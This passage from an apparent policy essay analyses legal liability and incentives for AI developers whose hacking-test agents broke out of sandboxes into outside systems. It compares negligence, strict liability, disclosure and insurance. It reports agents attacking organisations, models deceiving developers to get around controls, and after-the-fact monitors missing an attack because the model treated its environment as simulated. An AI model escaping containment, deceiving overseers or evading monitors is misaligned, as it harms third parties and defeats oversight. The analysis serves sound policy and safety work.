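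The choice of rule affects how many tests developers run. With the check, each test costs the developer $90,000 under strict liability but only $40,000 under negligence, because victims bear the remaining $50,000. If the test is worth $70,000 to the developer, they will run it under negligence but cancel it under strict liability. Cancelling is the right decision if nobody else benefits. But if the test also gives the public $50,000 worth of information about a dangerous model, it is worth $120,000 in total and should go ahead. Strict liability would still stop it. A government that wanted strict liability without losing useful tests could subsidise them.

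Courts also need less information under strict liability (Shavell 2005, *Liability for Accidents*). They only have to measure the harm, whereas in a negligence claim they must also work out which precautions were worth taking, and nobody has reliable figures like the example's 4% and 1% for real AI tests. Strict liability also gives developers a reason to take precautions that a court cannot observe, such as having staff read alerts attentively, which negligence gives them little reason to take.

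According to Shavell, uncertainty about what a court will require tends to make people take too much care. But a standard that is far too high may have no effect. If courts required isolation in the example, a developer would still do only the check, because the check and the resulting damages would cost it $90,000 on average, compared with $160,000 for meeting the court's standard.

Shavell (2018) calls it a serious policy mistake to reserve strict liability for uncommon activities, because this exempts every common activity, however dangerous. Under this restriction, if hacking tests became routine enough for a court to call them common, developers would escape strict liability just as the number of accidents was probably rising.

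### When nobody traces the break-in

The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing, so a developer can expect that some victims will never find out whose agent was in their systems. For example, victims might trace only one in four break-ins to the developer.

| Rule | Expected liability without the check | Expected liability with the check | Saving | Does the developer pay $40,000 for the check? |
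|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $50,000 | $12,500 | $37,500 | No |
| Negligence | $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 | Yes |

A negligence rule works better here because doing the check frees the developer from all liability, even for accidents the check fails to prevent. But this is true only when victims trace between 20% and about 27% of break-ins. If they trace more, the developer does the check under either rule, and if they trace fewer, it skips the check under both.

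The advantage also depends on how courts handle causation, because in the example a quarter of the accidents would have happened even with the check. If courts could identify those accidents and reject claims over them, the check would save the developer only $37,500 under negligence too, so the developer would skip it. Shavell notes that courts often lack the information to identify such accidents.

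The economic loss rule weakens the incentive further. If courts compensated victims for only a fifth of the $5 million, the check would save the developer $10,000 under negligence and $7,500 under strict liability. On these assumptions, the threat of a lawsuit would not lead a developer to take even a cheap and obviously sensible precaution.

One solution is to multiply the damages. If victims trace one break-in in four, the developer should pay four times the harm, or $20 million, for each one they trace. Its expected liability is then the same as if victims had traced every break-in, and under strict liability the check again saves $150,000. California judges could not easily do this without a new statute, because punitive damages there require malice, oppression or fraud. Congress has done something similar for victims of price-fixing, who can recover three times their losses.

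A legislature could instead require developers to tell the victims. If victims could then trace half of the break-ins, up from the current share, the check would save $75,000 under strict liability and the developer would do it. Existing reporting duties mostly don't cover these cases. State data-breach laws generally require the business that holds people's data to notify those people, but here that business is the victim and may not have noticed the break-in. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. The Act also covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. That provision might apply to OpenAI's agents.

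### Why a developer might prefer not to look

A developer can report only the break-ins it knows about, and it will usually learn of them from its own logs. But liability can discourage a company from looking, as the law professor Jennifer Arlen explained in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994). Monitoring reduces a company's liability by discouraging wrongdoing, but it increases liability for any wrongdoing that still happens, because the authorities are more likely to find out about it.

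*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) gives an example in which fines discourage a company from monitoring its employees. Without monitoring, five employees break the law and the authorities detect one offence in five, so the company expects to pay one fine. With monitoring, only three employees break the law, but the authorities detect half of the offences, so the company expects to pay one and a half fines plus the cost of monitoring. The company is better off not monitoring, although monitoring would prevent two offences. Increasing the fine does not help, since one and a half large fines still cost more than one.

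The argument applies to reviewing logs but not to checking the network, because a network check prevents break-ins without making the remaining ones easier to detect. The incentive to monitor may be even weaker for AI agents than for employees. Employees may behave better if they know their company is watching, because they fear dismissal or prison, but an agent has no such fear. The developer therefore benefits from monitoring an agent only if it stops the agent in time or learns something that prevents the next break-in. Live monitoring can do both, but a search of old logs comes too late to stop the break-ins it finds.

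Anthropic's review was a search of this second kind. Without it, the two organisations that had noticed nothing would probably not have sued, but afterwards they knew whom to sue and had a published account of what had gone wrong. Anthropic then increased its legal risk by widening the search and withdrawing its milder explanation of the models' behaviour. A lawyer who cared only about minimising liability for past tests would probably have advised against all of this.

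Anthropic went ahead with its review despite the risk of liability, so fear of liability evidently does not always deter developers. But it acted two days after OpenAI's disclosure, when it could expect questions about its own tests. It may also have thought that the facts would come out eventually, or that the victims ought to know. Its review does not show that a developer would do the same when no other company had just made such a disclosure.

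Rules that make liability depend on knowledge further discourage companies from monitoring their tests. Employees who never check what an agent is doing cannot be guilty of letting its break-in continue. If courts combined everything a company's staff knew, each new internal report would add to the case against the company. Very harsh penalties can also discourage monitoring. Hamdani and Klement argue that the threat of putting a professional firm out of business, as happened to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, can make its members less willing to monitor for misconduct.

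### Making it cheaper to look

Wilful blindness is the legal doctrine usually applied to people who avoid finding things out, but it would rarely apply to developers who don't read their test logs. It requires a person to believe that the fact they are avoiding probably exists, and break-ins were so rare in Anthropic's first review that a developer could leave almost any log unread without believing that it probably contained one.

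Lower liability for developers that report harm themselves would work better. Suppose a developer discovers that its agent has done $5 million of harm, and there is a one-in-four chance that the victim will trace it. The developer expects to pay $1.25 million if it keeps quiet and $5 million if it reports, so reporting costs it an extra $3.75 million. Now suppose it must pay five times the harm if someone else uncovers it first, but only the actual harm if it reports. Keeping quiet would then cost it $6.25 million on average, more than the $5 million it would pay if it reported.

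The higher damages would also have to apply to a developer that never checked its test runs for break-ins, or not checking would remain the cheapest option. The developer would then save $1.25 million for each break-in it found and reported. At Anthropic's initial rate of three incidents in 141,006 runs, that saving would justify spending up to about $27 to review each run.

Arlen and Kraakman recommend a scheme much like this, which they call a composite regime. Penalties are high, but a company pays less if it monitors, investigates and reports. It still pays enough to cover the harm, so it also has a reason to prevent accidents and avoid activities whose harms outweigh their benefits.

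The federal Sentencing Guidelines for companies have offered similar reductions since 1991. Prompt reporting, cooperation and acceptance of responsibility can cut the minimum recommended fine by as much as 95%. Arlen and Kraakman think the Guidelines still do not give companies the right incentives to monitor and report. A more basic problem for AI tests is that the Guidelines apply only after a criminal conviction, and developers mostly face civil claims.

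Courts could also treat a failure to monitor as negligence in itself. A developer that monitored properly would escape liability, so it would have less to fear from what it found. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. If running the models in a test cost $100,000, monitoring would cost about $20,000. In the example, $50,000 of expected harm remains after the network check, so monitoring would be worthwhile if it prevented at least 40% of that.

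Judges would have to decide what counts as proper monitoring, which is hard even for the developers. When Anthropic tested its monitors on its own incidents, the new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. Monitors that read transcripts afterwards would have missed the malicious package, because Claude Mythos 5's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

Another model is the Justice Department's policy on good-faith security research. Since 2022 the department has told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges against people who look for security flaws in good faith and try to avoid causing harm. Johnson reports that Leonard Bailey, who doubts that the CFAA covers the 2026 incidents, helped develop the department's approach. A similar policy could protect evaluators from prosecution if they checked the network, watched the agent, stopped it promptly, told the victims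 and kept the logs.

Anthropic already asks outside evaluators to follow practices that could serve as a first draft:

- The sandbox has no internet access by default, and the evaluator verifies this before every evaluation.
- The prompt states which targets and actions are allowed, as an instruction ("You should not access the internet") and not as a claim about the environment.
- The model first tries to escape from the sandbox under close human supervision, so that the evaluator can fix any weakness.
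- The evaluator confirms that the exercise is solvable, because an agent with an impossible task often looks for a way around it.
- A live monitor ends any run that goes outside the permitted scope.

Such a list would need regular updating, and following it should not excuse a developer from paying for the cleanup. Otherwise the developer would have no reason to take a useful precaution that was not on the list. Keeping the logs secret would also be a mistake. Arlen and Kraakman report that by the end of 1996 at least 18 American states had some form of legal privilege for companies' environmental audits, and they think these laws also give companies poor incentives. A privilege for AI test logs would encourage developers to look for problems, but it would deprive victims of the evidence they need most.

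### Evidence from other industries

In 1993 the Justice Department began to promise immunity to the first member of a price-fixing cartel that confessed before an investigation started. Applications for immunity rose from about one a year to more than one a month. The increase is encouraging, but cartel members hurry to confess because another member might confess first. A developer whose agent acted alone has no accomplice who could do that, although an employee or contractor might report what happened.

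Aviation is closer to AI testing because most mistakes in aviation are accidental. The US Federal Aviation Administration normally waives the penalty for pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days to a system run by NASA. The waiver does not cover accidents or crimes. Pilots and others have filed well over a million reports, many of them about mistakes that hurt nobody. The harmless runs on Anthropic's open connection would be the AI equivalent of those mistakes. They far outnumbered the break-ins, and a report about any of them could have led someone to close the connection.

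Hospitals provide some evidence that disclosure need not be ruinous. In 2001 the University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when it was at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues found in 2010 that new claims had fallen by about a third, from 7.03 to 4.52 per 100,000 patient encounters. The study had no comparison hospital, and malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the programme may not have caused the drop. Still, disclosure did not bring the surge in claims that hospital lawyers often feared. But Anthropic's victims, unlike most patients, did not know that something had gone wrong.

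Ryan Calo told Axios that negligence law can push AI companies towards stronger testing and controls, as it has in computer security. That is plausible, but security has also improved because companies lose money when criminals break into their systems. AI companies have less of this incentive in a hacking test, because much of the loss falls on somebody else.

### Insurance

Liability insurance can weaken a developer's reason to be careful, because the insurer pays most claims. If the developer's premium is the same whether or not it checks the network, it saves $40,000 by skipping the check. An insurer can restore the incentive by charging careful customers less or refusing to cover careless ones. After ransomware losses rose around 2020, for example, many cyber insurers began to require multi-factor authentication, which takes more than a password to log in.

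The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators to let them offer policies that exclude AI-related claims. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Both moves came before the testing incidents became public. No insurer appears to have published terms for hacking tests, and without past claims an insurer would struggle to tell a 1% risk from a 4% one.

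A large developer without insurance would still have a strong reason to be careful because it could pay damages, but a small evaluator might not have the money. If the evaluator had $1 million to lose, the check would reduce its expected losses under strict liability by only $30,000, even if victims traced every break-in, so it would skip the check. Compulsory insurance would help, provided the insurer inspected the tests.

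Insurance can also discourage disclosure. Liability policies commonly forbid customers to admit fault or offer compensation without the insurer's consent. A company that published an account as candid as Anthropic's might risk losing its coverage.

### How the doctrines compare

The ratings below are judgments about how each doctrine would affect a developer if courts applied it to AI tests. The last row adds the composite regime as applied to civil claims.

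| Doctrine | Precautions | Monitoring | Disclosure | Record-keeping | Risk of losing useful tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking offences that require intent | Little effect | Hurts slightly | Hurts slightly | Little effect | Low |
| Recklessness | Helps against known dangers | Mixed | Hurts | Mixed | Moderate |
| Innocent agent | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect | Low |
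| Vicarious liability for AI agents | Helps | Hurts | Hurts | Hurts slightly | High |
| Collective knowledge | Helps slightly | Hurts | Hurts | Hurts | Moderate |
| Negligence | Helps | Helps if courts require it | Hurts | Helps careful developers | Low |
| Strict liability | Helps if victims trace the harm | Hurts | Hurts | Hurts slightly | High |
| Strict liability with credit for monitoring and reporting | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps | Moderate |

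Nearly every doctrine discourages disclosure, because a developer that comes forward gives victims and prosecutors a case they might never have had. The composite regime does best on the first four measures, but it would need a statute. Of the rules courts can already apply, negligence looks best, as long as judges treat monitoring as part of reasonable care and victims can recover their investigation costs.

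The effect on record-keeping depends on what the records contain. The written risk assessments that Cohen and colleagues recommend would help a careful developer defend itself, but a memo warning that nobody is watching the agents would strengthen the case against a developer whose managers ignored it. Arlen and Kraakman give the example of Princeton Newport, a securities firm whose own trading records and taped phone calls the government used as evidence. A developer that fears this may write less down, or conduct its investigations through lawyers to keep them confidential.

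A legal duty to keep records would remove that choice. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. Extending that requirement to hacking tests would be a small step.

### What developers changed without a judgment

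Anthropic and OpenAI changed their practices substantially before any court ruled against them. Anthropic paused its hacking tests, then resumed them with a system that blocks an agent's attempt to leave the sandbox, ends the task and alerts a person. It admitted that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense" and had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the tests.

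OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in August. It said meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. In November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which sets out its safeguards from training to release. According to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a Japanese news report on that page, OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection and automatically stops the work if a model gets online.

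OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. Stan (2026) reported that OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an agent that had reached the internet from a training sandbox. The two times are not directly comparable, because the 35 seconds start only when someone decides to intervene. Most of the 2.5 hours may have passed before anyone made that decision, and a faster switch would not shorten that delay.

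These changes show that better precautions were possible and that large developers could afford them. They could also help a court decide what to expect of a reasonable evaluator. They do not show that liability is unnecessary, because the developers were already under pressure. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news item on Representative Ted Lieu's website, reports that state attorneys general had asked OpenAI to preserve its documents and that members of Congress were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill. OpenAI also had its own interests to protect, since its agents had attacked its internal research systems as well as Hugging Face.

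Before the Hugging Face attack became public, OpenAI resumed hacking tests within two days of finding its package server compromised. After the attack became public, it halted much more work for much longer. OpenAI knew far more by then, including that an outsider had suffered harm, so publicity may not explain the whole difference.

Anthropic's record before July suggests that a developer acts sooner on risks it mostly bears itself. In the spring it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and it restricted access to its models and customer data. By its own account, this effort missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. Anthropic had protected its own systems long before it paid the same attention to tests that endangered other people's systems. Economists would expect this of a company that does not have to pay for the harm it causes to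 outsiders.

Developers can also reverse voluntary changes, particularly if the precautions slow their work and a competitor skips them. The court order California wants would prevent OpenAI from doing so, but it would not bind any other developer.
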